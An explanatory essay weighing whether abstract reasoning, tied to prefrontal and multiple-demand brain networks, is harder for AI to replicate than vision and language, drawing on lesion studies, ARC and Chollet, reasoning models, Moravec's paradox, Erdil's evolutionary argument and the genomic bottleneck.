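# Whether abstract reasoning in the frontal cortex is harder to replicate than vision and language

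## What the question asks

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. They reached roughly human accuracy at labelling photographs in the mid-2010s, and within a few years they were writing fluent prose. Abstract reasoning means working out an answer from relations or rules that do not depend on the particular objects shown. Neuroscientists associate it with the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, and people have long disagreed about whether it is harder to build than vision or language. The disagreement affects forecasts of artificial intelligence, because success with images and text is weak evidence about how much work remains if reasoning is harder. Engineers may already have done most of the work if reasoning is easier or is much the same problem.

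### Three abilities and the brain areas behind them

A person uses vision to recognize a mug on the table and name it. She uses language to understand which animal ran when she hears "the dog that the cat scratched ran away." She uses abstract reasoning when she reads 8:10, 8:25 and 8:40 on a bus timetable and expects the next bus at 8:55. This reasoning is abstract because the rule (add the same amount each time) would work equally well for house numbers or the spacing of fence posts.

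Recognising the mug depends on the ventral visual stream, a chain of visual areas that runs from the back of the brain along the underside of the temporal lobe. Saying the word "mug" also uses language areas, so naming the mug tests language as well as vision.

Following the sentence depends on the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas, mostly on the left, that are active when people understand or produce sentences. To locate it in one person, researchers scan her brain while she reads sentences and then lists of pronounceable nonwords, and look for areas that are more active for the sentences. *The Extended Language Network* (Wolna, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compiled such scans from 772 people and found 17 areas outside the frontal and temporal core that respond to both written and spoken language, most of them selective for language. Even so, the language-selective areas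 of this larger network take up less than 5% of the brain's grey matter. They also seem to contribute little to reasoning. *The Language Network Reliably “Tracks” Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli* (2024) reviews studies in which the language areas show little or no response to arithmetic, logic or computer code. Some people who lose language after brain damage keep their other abilities.

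Finding the rule in the timetable draws on the multiple-demand network, a set of areas in the frontal lobe and the parietal lobe behind it that become active in many kinds of difficult task. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, mapped the network in 449 people by overlaying three comparisons: a harder against an easier memory task, arithmetic against listening to stories, and a harder against an easier reasoning puzzle. In the harder puzzle, people worked out whether two patterned shapes differed in shape or in texture, then judged whether a second pair differed in the same way. The three comparisons overlapped most strongly in 10 of the 180 areas mapped in each hemisphere, and 17 areas around these were involved more weakly. The network also extends beyond the frontal and parietal lobes. Mione, Prins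 and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, describe nine separate patches, including one at the back of the temporal lobe and one in the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes.

### Why "frontal cortex" is too loose

The term "frontal cortex", which people often use when posing this question, is too broad. The rear of the frontal lobe contains the motor areas, which prepare and command movement, and a region that directs the eyes. The frontal lobe also contains part of the language network, including part of Broca's area, a region on the left that the surgeon Paul Broca announced in 1861 as the seat of speech.

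Researchers long argued about whether Broca's area serves language or difficult thinking in general. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, scanned 40 people and found that it does both, in different places. One patch was more active for sentences than for nonwords, and its activity mostly did not depend on how hard other tasks were, although its rear portion did respond to harder versions of two of them (remembering digits, and the Stroop task, in which people must suppress a habitual response). The patches around it behaved like the rest of the multiple-demand network, becoming more active as arithmetic, spatial memory and response-inhibition tasks got harder. The exact boundary between the patches differs from person to person, so averaging many brains tends to blur it. The researchers therefore located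 the patches separately in each person. *Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex estimated within the individual respond differentially* (2023) replicates the finding using the same approach.

The replication places both kinds of patch inside the prefrontal cortex, so replacing "frontal" with "prefrontal" excludes the motor areas but still includes some language cortex. The question is really about the prefrontal areas of the multiple-demand network, together with the network's parietal areas. This distinction also affects how to read the AI record, because a program that writes good sentences has already matched something that part of the human frontal lobe does.

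### What brain damage adds

A brain scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task would fail without it. Researchers study patients with localised damage to find out whether the area is necessary.

Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, recruited 247 patients with damage on one side of the brain, mostly from strokes or tumours. In their analogy test, patients looked at sets of coloured numbers that followed a hidden rule and chose which of two further sets followed the same one. The numbers might grow, or one might be the odd one out, and on half the questions the rule moved to a different feature, such as from colour to size. Healthy people scored 79%, patients with damage towards the back of the brain 77%, and patients with frontal damage 68%. Patients with right frontal damage scored lowest, at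 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Every group scored above 96% when they only had to match similar material by appearance. The groups also did not differ on picture naming or understanding grammar, so the frontal patients as a group had trouble with rules but not with these language tasks.

That contrast is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same hospital team had earlier tested 227 patients on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. The team admitted only patients who passed checks on naming and perception, and at least 116 of them reappear in the later sample. Some of the agreement between groups on naming therefore comes from how the researchers chose their patients. The normal scores on matching by appearance are better evidence, because the task closely resembles the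 analogy test but leaves out the abstract rule.

Raven's matrices are the standard test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems when past learning is of little help. *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices* (2025) describes each item as a 3 × 3 grid of figures with the bottom right one missing. The person must infer the rules of the grid to find the figure that completes it. On a 12-item set, Cipolotti and colleagues found that healthy people averaged 8.7 correct, patients with frontal damage 7.1, and patients with damage outside the frontal lobe 8.1. The difference between healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobe was too small to be statistically reliable.

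On present evidence, the case that reasoning needs the prefrontal cortex is much stronger than the case that it needs the parietal areas active alongside it. The amount of damage inside the multiple-demand network did not predict a patient's Raven's score, and Mole and colleagues found no significant contribution from the rear of the parietal lobe to either analogy or deduction. However, *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (2026) cites work in which the extent of damage to multiple-demand regions, but not to nearby language regions, predicted how much fluid intelligence a patient had lost. Cipolotti and colleagues object that one such study, by Woolgar and colleagues, included only nine patients with parietal damage, and that they could not reproduce the parietal result in their own, larger group. They concede that their failure to find an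 effect does not rule one out, because their patients had damage on only one side and the intact parietal lobe on the other side may have compensated.

### Three meanings of "harder to replicate"

Replicating an ability means building a system that does the task about as well as people do, across a similar range of unfamiliar material. A system can do this with internal steps entirely unlike the brain's. Matching the brain's mechanism is a stronger demand because the system must also reach its answers by the same steps.

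"Harder" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the algorithm is harder to discover, so people need more time and insight to find a procedure (often a learning procedure) that produces the ability. It can mean that the ability takes more computation or data to train and run once someone knows the procedure. In extreme cases, a procedure is easy to state but infeasible to run, such as simulating the whole of evolution, which nobody has the computing power to do. Finally, "harder" can mean that the brain's own mechanism is harder to reverse-engineer, which is a problem for neuroscience and may or may not be a problem for engineers.

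One kind of puzzle shows how much these meanings can differ. Mole and colleagues gave their patients questions such as this: if Lucy is braver than Samantha, and Samantha is braver than Rebecca, is Lucy braver than Rebecca? Some questions had no settled answer. If Chris gets better grades than both Helen and Dorothy, nothing follows about how Helen and Dorothy compare. A beginner can write a program that gets all of these right once the names and relations are in a fixed format. The program stores each statement as an arrow from the greater to the lesser, and it answers "yes" only if a chain of arrows leads from the first name in the question to the second. Arrows lead from Lucy through Samantha to Rebecca. No arrow leads from Helen, so the program does not conclude that she gets better grades than Dorothy. The procedure is easy to find and takes very little computation.

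Researchers still dispute how the brain answers the same questions. Mole and colleagues examined the proposal that people place the names along an imagined line, which would engage the right hemisphere because of its role in spatial thinking. If so, damage on the right should do most harm where the names form a line, as with Lucy, Samantha and Rebecca. But patients with right frontal damage did worse than those with left frontal damage only on the questions without a settled answer, where they scored 48%, about what guessing would give. Another proposal is that the right frontal lobe keeps track of uncertainty. That fits this result, but it does not explain why the same patients struggled with the analogy test, in which every question had a definite answer. Mole and colleagues suggest that both tasks require a person to hold several new representations in mind at once. This is a reasonable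 guess, but it is far from describing a circuit that someone could copy.

The arrow program handles only one kind of question in one format, while a person can apply the same logic to heights, prices or the order of runners in a race without being told that it applies. The real dispute is whether a program with that broader ability would also be easy to find and take little computation to run. The example does show that our ignorance of the prefrontal cortex is not enough to conclude, as people often do, that abstract reasoning will be hard to build. It is a reason to think that the cortex's mechanism will be hard to copy, but builders may not need to copy it.

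### Two arguments from evolution

Both sides appeal to evolution, and they often run together two arguments that have different conclusions.

The existence argument starts from the fact that evolution produced human reasoning without planning, by selection among random variations. Engineers can plan ahead, so they should be able to find a way to produce it too.

The optimisation-time argument, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that the longer an ability has been evolving, the harder it is to replicate. Animals have been seeing for hundreds of millions of years and reasoning abstractly for a small fraction of that time, so reasoning should be easier to build than vision.

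The existence argument is about whether engineers can succeed. It applies equally to vision, language and reasoning, so it cannot rank them by difficulty. It also faces an objection from observation selection effects, since only a world that produced observers contains anyone to notice that evolution succeeded. Moravec's argument does rank the abilities, but it assumes that the time evolution took to produce an ability is a fair guide to how hard it is to engineer. Evolution's success alone therefore doesn't show that an ability is easy to replicate, a conclusion that only something like Moravec's argument could support. Neither argument gives any reason to think that the brain's own mechanism will be easy to work out.

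### Four views

Some hold that reasoning is harder to replicate than vision and language, and that the methods that worked for images and text will not be enough to produce it. Others hold that it is easier, because the long, difficult part of evolution was the development of perception and movement, which came before abstract thought. A third view is that the whole cortex uses one learning algorithm, so a method that can learn vision and language should also learn to reason, given suitable inputs and enough training. A fourth is that the brain has no separate reasoning circuit to copy, because many areas produce reasoning together while also doing other jobs.

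## The view that reasoning is the harder part

People who hold this view usually accept that neural networks are very good at recognising things and producing fluent text, but argue that reasoning requires a different kind of learning. Most of the well-known statements of the view date from 1998 to 2022, before language models trained to reason at length became common, so readers can now check them against what happened.

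A network that labels photographs maps an input to an output. Its builders train it on about a million labelled pictures, and a new photograph of a dog usually resembles the dogs in that collection closely enough for the same mapping to work. The question about Lucy, Samantha and Rebecca instead requires a person to fit the names into the slots of a rule (if A is braver than B and B is braver than C, then A is braver than C). Researchers call this variable binding. On harder questions she may have to combine rules she has never used together, and search through several combinations to find one that gives the answer. In a Raven's matrix she has to infer the rule itself from a handful of figures.

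### How many rules could explain a small puzzle

Searching for an unstated rule soon takes a lot of computation. The puzzle below is modeled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet released in 2019. In each ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and must produce the "after" version of a new grid.

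A puzzle might use 3 × 3 grids. In the first example, the "before" grid has a red cell in the top left corner, and the "after" grid has a blue cell in the bottom right corner. In the second, the "before" grid has a blue cell at the left end of the middle row and a red cell in the top right corner, and the "after" grid has a red cell in the bottom right corner and a blue cell in the bottom left. Suppose the solver knows four operations: mirror the grid left to right, rotate it 90 degrees clockwise, drop every coloured cell to the bottom of its column, and swap red with blue.

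A candidate rule is a sequence of these operations. There are 4 rules of one step, 16 of two steps and 64 of three. No rule of one or two steps fits the first example, but 15 of the three-step rules do. Two of these are two quarter-turns followed by a colour swap, and mirror, drop and swap. The second example rules out the former, because two quarter-turns would leave the red cell in the middle row. Six rules fit both examples. They are the six possible orderings of mirror, drop and swap, and they all produce the same result.

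A computer can check 84 candidates instantly. But ARC grids use ten colours, so "swap two colours" is really 45 different operations, and the solver's list grows from 4 to 48. With *b* operations there are *b*^*d* rules of *d* steps:

| Steps in the rule | Rules from 4 operations | Rules from 48 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 48 |
| 2 | 16 | 2,304 |
| 3 | 64 | 110,592 |
| 6 | 4,096 | about 12.2 billion |

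Real puzzles also need conditional rules and operations on parts of the grid, such as "the largest shape", so the true count grows even faster. In the 2025 edition of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet attributes the limits of program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits given examples, to this growth. He judged that the method could so far produce only very short programs.

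A standard photograph classifier, by comparison, picks from a fixed list of perhaps 1,000 labels. It scores them all in one pass and uses no more computation on a hard photograph than on an easy one.

The size of the search explains only part of the difference. The connections of a photograph classifier have far more than 12 billion possible settings, yet training still finds a good one. This works because a small change to a connection changes the output slightly, and the training procedure uses that change to work out which way to adjust the connection. A small change to a rule in the puzzle gives no such guidance. Replacing "mirror" with "turn" can move every cell in the grid, and a rule with two of its three steps right may look no better than a rule with none right.

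People notice that the colours have swapped and that things have sunk, and they test one or two ideas instead of trying 110,592 rules. Chollet proposes to imitate this by training a network on many successful searches to suggest which operations to try next. If its suggestions cut the options at each step from 48 to 3, a six-step search would shrink from 12.2 billion rules to 729. A lot therefore depends on whether networks can learn to make good suggestions. This is a kind of pattern recognition, which networks are known to be good at.

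### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet doubts that ordinary training will produce the rest of the process. He distinguishes two ways of forming an abstraction. One is to group things by overall similarity, as when someone sorts beetles into rough types by how they look. The other is to find an exact match in structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job and writes one function to replace both. He argues that the first underlies perception and intuition, that the second underlies reasoning and planning, and that deep learning is good only at the first.

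His examples show that neural networks and hand-written programs are each badly suited to the other's job. A network can learn to sort lists of five numbers, but it needs a great deal of data, makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained for lists of ten. A sorting program takes a few lines and works on a list of any length. But a programmer who tries to recognise handwritten digits without machine learning might write thousands of lines to reach 90% accuracy. This is good evidence that networks trained in the usual way are a poor fit for exact rules, but weaker evidence that reasoning is harder overall, because here the reasoning task has the shorter solution. The hard part is getting a system to find the sorting program for itself.

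That concern shapes the definition of intelligence in Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what was built into the system and how much experience it needed. The 2025 textbook describes it as a ratio between the information available to a system, whether innate or learned, and the range of new situations it can handle. If two programs can handle the same range of unfamiliar games, but one needed a thousand practice games and the other needed ten million, the first is more intelligent. Skill at a single fixed task counts for little, because engineers can improve it by adding more data or hand-written rules.

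Chollet designed ARC to measure this, and for some years the results supported his view. By his account, language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but their scores on the first ARC set rose only from 0% to around 10% when they were given no extra computation during the test. He expects his readers to score above 95%.

Chollet's standard is stricter than replication. A system could replicate human reasoning and still rate poorly on his ratio if it needed thousands of lifetimes of text to learn it. Language models learned to write from far more words than any child hears, so language would not count as solved on this measure either. The definition therefore supports the view that reasoning is harder only if networks learn reasoning less efficiently than they learn vision and language. The flat ARC scores up to 2024 were some evidence that they do.

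### Old words in new combinations

An older argument concerns compositionality, the ability to understand a new combination from its familiar parts. Anyone who knows what "twice" means and learns a new verb can immediately do the new action twice.

The psychologist Gary Marcus tested a simple version of this in 1998. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which always end in 0. A person who sees a few of these examples concludes that the output is the same as the input, and can then copy an odd number such as 1111. The networks tended to copy the earlier digits but put a 0 at the end. They had learned each digit position separately, and the last digit had always been 0 in training. To copy any number, a network needs something like a variable that stands for whatever the input is.

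Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni made a similar point about language in their 2018 paper *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their networks learned to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The training set contained "jump" only on its own, along with many combinations of the other verbs. When tested on "jump twice" and similar commands, the networks got almost all of them wrong. In his Nautilus article *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, Marcus cited work by Lake, Baroni and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio as confirmation that his 1998 findings still held for more modern networks.

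These critics agreed more about the weakness than about how to fix it. Marcus wanted systems that manipulate explicit symbols, as computer programs do. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, contrasts two traditions. In one, researchers treat step-by-step reasoning as the essence of intelligence and write the rules of inference by hand. In the other, they start from learning and let representations emerge from data. All three belong to the second tradition, but Bengio and LeCun thought learning would need new mechanisms before it could produce reasoning, and each proposed some.

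### Machinery for slow thinking

*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast, habitual and hard to put into words, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and mostly expressible in language. A driver on her usual route can rely on System 1 and chat to a passenger, but when roadworks block the way she needs System 2 and asks for quiet, because she has to think about one thing at a time. Goyal and Bengio judged that the neural networks of their day were fairly good at System 1 processing but lacked System 2.

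Goyal and Bengio's diagnosis concerns inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learning system to prefer one explanation of its data over another. Every learner needs some, since many rules fit any finite set of examples. Image networks, for example, are built on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture, so they need not learn to recognise a cat separately in every corner. The two researchers proposed similar assumptions for deliberate thought. One is that each piece of knowledge involves only a few variables, as a sentence does. Another is that when the world changes, the cause usually lies in one or two of those variables, so a driver who learns that a road has closed need not relearn how to drive. They also wanted knowledge to come in reusable pieces that apply to many objects.

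They thought that networks already had part of what variable binding requires, in a mechanism called attention. Each stored item has a key, which works like a name or type, and a value, which holds its content. The network forms a query for what it needs, compares the query with every key, and mixes the values according to how well their keys match:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are the lists of queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of a key, and the softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. The same later computation can then work on Lucy in one question and Chris in the next, depending on whose key matches the query. According to Goyal and Bengio, two things were missing, the ability to make a definite choice where attention gives a blend and a way to work out which pieces of knowledge to combine. They borrowed a possible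 remedy from global workspace theory, which holds that specialised parts of the brain compete to put information into a shared space that all the others can read. In this theory, thinking has to proceed in steps because the space holds so little at once.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the prefrontal cortex a more definite role in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In his design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world and an actor proposes a series of actions. A world model predicts where those actions would lead, and a cost module scores the result so that the actor can revise its plan before acting. A configurator adjusts all the other modules to suit the task. LeCun suggested that it may correspond to the parts of the prefrontal cortex responsible for executive control. He left open how the configurator would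 learn to break a complex task into smaller goals, which is a large part of planning. He has kept to the general approach, announcing in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build systems around world models.

### Adding a prefrontal module to a language model

The neuroscientist Ida Momennejad has tried to add the missing control without designing a new network. In an interview for Microsoft Research, she argued for a "prefrontal cortex" for AI, starting from planning tests that she and her colleagues had given to eight language models. The models read a description of a building or a group of friends and had to find the shortest route between two rooms or the shortest way to pass on a message. In some tests, a door was then closed or a shortcut opened. All eight models performed unevenly, including GPT-4, which did best. Their routes used doors that did not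 exist, went in circles, or took a detour between adjoining rooms. They had more trouble with a branching layout of six or seven rooms than with a simpler layout of 15.

GPT-4 could often tell that a route was impossible when asked separately, which suggested to Momennejad that the model had many of the component skills of planning but failed to coordinate them. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) tried to supply the coordination with a program that calls GPT-4 repeatedly, in a different role each time. One call sets a subgoal. Another, the Actor, proposes two possible moves, and a Monitor sends back any that break the rules. A Predictor works out the position each legal move would lead to, and the program looks two moves ahead in this way. An Evaluator estimates how far each resulting position is from the goal, and the program takes the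 more promising move. An Orchestrator decides when the plan is complete.

The main test was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers disguised it as a puzzle about moving numbers between lists so that GPT-4 could not just reproduce a published solution. They compared the planner with five other ways of using GPT-4: asking it directly, giving it examples of complete solutions, giving it examples with the intermediate steps written out, having several copies debate the answer, and an earlier search method called tree of thought.

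| Task | GPT-4 asked directly | Best of the other methods | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 3 discs | 11% | 46% | 74% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 4 discs | 2% | 5% | 24% |
| Shortest route of four steps | 20% | 50% | 95% |
| Best route after rewards change | 31% | 54% | 48% |
| Delivery planning (Logistics) | 7% | 17% | 24% |
| Block stacking with disguised names | 0.2% | 10.6% | 27.4% |

The gain on the Tower of Hanoi came from several parts of the planner. It solved 27% of the three-disc problems without the Monitor, 32% without the search ahead, and 50% without the subgoals. The Monitor also reduced illegal moves to zero, from 30% for GPT-4 alone. The researchers had written a good strategy into the instructions for choosing subgoals, which could also explain the gain. To check this, they gave GPT-4 the same strategy without the planner, and its best score was 50%.

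The results are less impressive as evidence that reasoning needs a prefrontal cortex. The roles only loosely resemble functions that neuroscientists assign to prefrontal areas, such as error monitoring in the anterior cingulate cortex. Momennejad said in the interview that the instructions need not mention the brain, and most of the roles also have counterparts in standard reinforcement learning. People wrote the instructions for each task. When the only examples came from the Tower of Hanoi, the planner solved 6.6% of the disguised block problems, although the two simpler methods in that comparison solved none. The planner also made many calls to GPT-4, about 43 for each three-disc problem.

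Above all, Mondal and colleagues did not compare the planner with any reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Their scores show that GPT-4 lacked coordination, but not that coordination has to come from a separate module. Momennejad still hopes to build coordination in. In a later talk, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* (Easterbrook and Momennejad), she presented the planner as a blueprint for future architectures "beyond transformers", the kind of network behind current language models.

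### The reply from reasoning models

The main reply to this view is that language models acquired much of the missing ability through training, with no prefrontal module and no new architecture. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training an early reasoning model by giving an ordinary language model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarding correct answers. One version had no examples of good reasoning to imitate, yet its success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 problems from AIME, a competition for strong American school students. As training went on, it wrote longer reasoning and began to go back over earlier steps and correct them, which is roughly what Mondal and colleagues had designed their Monitor to do.

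One proponent of the compositionality argument had already helped to give a similar answer to it. Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that a standard transformer could interpret new combinations of made-up words about as well as people do, after they trained it on a long series of small tasks that each required this skill. They had changed the training but not the network's design. Goyal and Bengio had allowed for this by describing built-in assumptions as a kind of "training data in disguise", for which more data can partly substitute. But they had also predicted that more data and computing power alone would not be enough.

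Whether that prediction failed depends on what counts as a new ingredient. Chollet counts extended computation during the test as one. He points out that every leading entry in the 2024 ARC competition either searched for a solution or adjusted the network during the test, while larger models without such methods had barely improved. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on the first ARC set that December, he accepted that it showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence. I think he is right that enlarging the older models would not have been enough. But the extra ingredient was a change in how developers trained and ran an existing kind of network, a much smaller change than supporters of this view had expected to need.

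Chollet's remaining objection was cost. The o3 model needed about $200 a puzzle for that score and over $20,000 a puzzle to reach 88%, which to him looked more like cracking a code with a supercomputer than like human thought. The objection is now much weaker on price, since the ARC Prize Foundation has verified a score of 98% from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at about half a dollar a puzzle. It is stronger when applied to training, because his ratio also counts all the text and practice problems that a model needed beforehand.

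Other critics pointed to long puzzles. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) examines reports that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses once puzzles pass a certain difficulty. A possible cause was that the models lost track of where the pieces were, so the researchers gave a language model a Tower of Hanoi interface that kept track for it, but its accuracy collapsed just as early.

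Even so, a model that collapses in this way may still have learned the rule. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 7 moves for three discs and 1,023 for ten. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish the three-disc puzzle 99% of the time and the ten-disc one 36% of the time. People also make mistakes over a thousand moves, and they would normally write a short program instead.

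Models may also plan less well in use than their training would allow. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) attributes part of this gap to the prompt, which is written by a person and differs from the text the model would produce. In an experiment on generating random sequences, the models' planning was limited at first, then shifted and settled as their own output accumulated. If the same holds for harder tasks, a poor first answer does not reliably show that a model lacks the ability.

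## The view that reasoning is the easier part

Moravec, the roboticist behind the optimisation-time argument, thought most people had the order of difficulty backwards. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox. They often shorten it to the slogan that what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa, which is a much stronger claim than Moravec's.

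In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) drew his evidence from robotics laboratories. He wrote that the early reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers, and the best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Two decades later, two desk-sized machines at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but someone had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

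### Moravec's explanation

Moravec thought that competition among human ancestors had left large parts of the brain efficiently organised for seeing and moving. He estimated that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old, too recent for the brain to have become good at it. On this account, chess feels harder than seeing because people are bad at chess, while they and most animals see so well that nobody notices the skill.

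Moravec used arithmetic as his extreme case. William Shanks spent several years working out π to 707 digits by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits during a few months of testing. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

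If natural selection has made human vision excellent and left human chess mediocre, a machine has to do more to match people at vision than at chess. It doesn't follow that vision is harder in itself, though Moravec claimed that too, writing that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". Only the first, weaker claim is needed to compare how hard human abilities are to replicate.

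### Erdil's two conditions

Age alone does not pick out the right abilities, according to Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore proposed that an ability will be hard to match if it meets two conditions:

- It is old, so natural selection has had time to improve the design. Selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is enormously valuable to bacteria in a laboratory dish, can take hundreds of generations to predominate.
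- It has strongly affected survival and reproduction, so selection kept working on it throughout that time.

Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but Erdil argues that it faced little selection before human culture took off, because an animal gains little by communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly. The reasoning skills that separate people from chimpanzees are too recent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that the things most innate to people are those most critical for survival, which need not be the simplest.

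Erdil adds the caveat that more time helps only if a better design exists. If evolution found the best possible design early, the hundreds of millions of years that followed did not improve it.

Erdil also suggests that we can identify a heavily optimised ability without knowing its history by looking at how much people differ in it. Under strong selection, nearly everyone ends up with a good version. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil thinks muscle control is harder than language, and language is harder than chess. People tend to rank them the other way round because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outstrip the rest. He expects machines to take over a task sooner if the best person far outperforms the median person after the same amount of training.

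He calls this one signal among many, and the condition about equal training is hard to meet. Almost every sighted adult has practised seeing during every waking hour since birth, while most have played little chess. Some of the uniformity of human vision may therefore come from practice. Researchers could compare chess players with equal training, but they would struggle to find adults with only 100 hours of visual experience.

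### What he expected machines to do first

In December 2024 Erdil expected the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, including AI research, to be among the earlier tasks automated, along with software engineering, writing novels, composing music, making digital art and large parts of senior management. He expected the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to take longer to automate because it demands more perception and dexterity, not because it is done in person. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person too, but their jobs don't demand much of either skill.

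Besides his argument from evolution, Erdil also expected earlier automation wherever an AI system could train on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Programming meets both conditions, because it is an evolutionarily recent skill and sites such as GitHub hold huge amounts of code. AI systems now write software, as he expected, but either condition could explain that success. A better test would be a recent skill with little data, or an old one with a lot, such as vision, since the internet is full of photographs.

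In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) extended the forecast to the whole American economy. He had three language models score about 19,000 work tasks on how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and how far the brain's algorithms surpass artificial ones. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. The index is useful for seeing what Erdil's theory implies, but it is weak evidence that the theory is true, because the models scored the tasks by the theory's own criteria. Schaal also acknowledges that examples in the models' instructions may have influenced them.

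### How much a genome can hold

Both versions of the argument assume that the improvements from evolution were stored somewhere. They had to be stored mainly in DNA, which can hold surprisingly little information.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possible letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Erdil gives 400 megabytes, which works out at roughly one bit per pair. He does not explain the figure, and 750 is the right one for the uncompressed sequence. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador rounds up to about a gigabyte in his own version of the calculation (Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares it to an hour or so of streaming video). The choice makes almost no difference when set against the size of the brain:

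| What has to be stored | Calculation | Size | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genome | 3 billion pairs × 2 bits | 750 megabytes | 1 |
| The strength of every synapse | 100 trillion × 8 bits | 100 terabytes | about 130,000 |
| The target of every synapse | 100 trillion × 37 bits | about 460 terabytes | about 620,000 |

A synapse is a connection between two neurons, and its strength corresponds to a weight in an artificial network. The middle row follows Erdil, who allows one byte per strength. The last row follows Zador, who counts the bits needed to identify the neuron each synapse connects to. Identifying one of about 100 billion neurons takes 37 bits, since 2^37 is about 137 billion.

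Even if the whole human genome went to wiring the brain, it would have only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Much of the genome has other functions, and people share a significant portion of it with plants. Neuroscientists call this mismatch between the genome's capacity and the number of synapses the genomic bottleneck.

Evolution therefore cannot have set the brain's weights one by one, as training does for an artificial network. Erdil concludes that it instead shaped the brain's architecture, learning rules and basic instincts, and that the weights come mostly from learning within a lifetime. He estimates that this learning takes 10^23 to 10^25 operations by age 30, assuming the brain does the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 per second for about a billion seconds. Leading AI systems already use at least that much computation, and far more data. Erdil reasons that where the brain is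 still better, it must have better algorithms, and he looks for those in abilities that are old and were strongly selected for.

### Whether the bottleneck weakens the argument

The genome's limited size weakens one version of this view. In *Mind Children*, Moravec described the sensory and motor parts of the brain as holding a billion years of experience about the world. If that means a vast store of facts, the genome has no room for it. Whatever evolution passed down about vision has to fit into a fraction of the genome's 750 megabytes, which is small enough that engineers can hope to find an equivalent or make up for its absence with more data.

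But a short description can still produce complex behaviour. Zador points out that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Young deer mice build burrows in the style of their own species even when foster mothers of another species raise them. None of this requires a separate instruction for each synapse. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, although the resulting grid is simple.

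Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether compact rules could also encode a useful skill. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits. A much smaller network, representing the genome, learned to generate the first network's weights from short labels attached to each pair of neurons. They alternated between training the two networks until the generated weights worked well without further training.

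| Task | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | about 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | about 98% |
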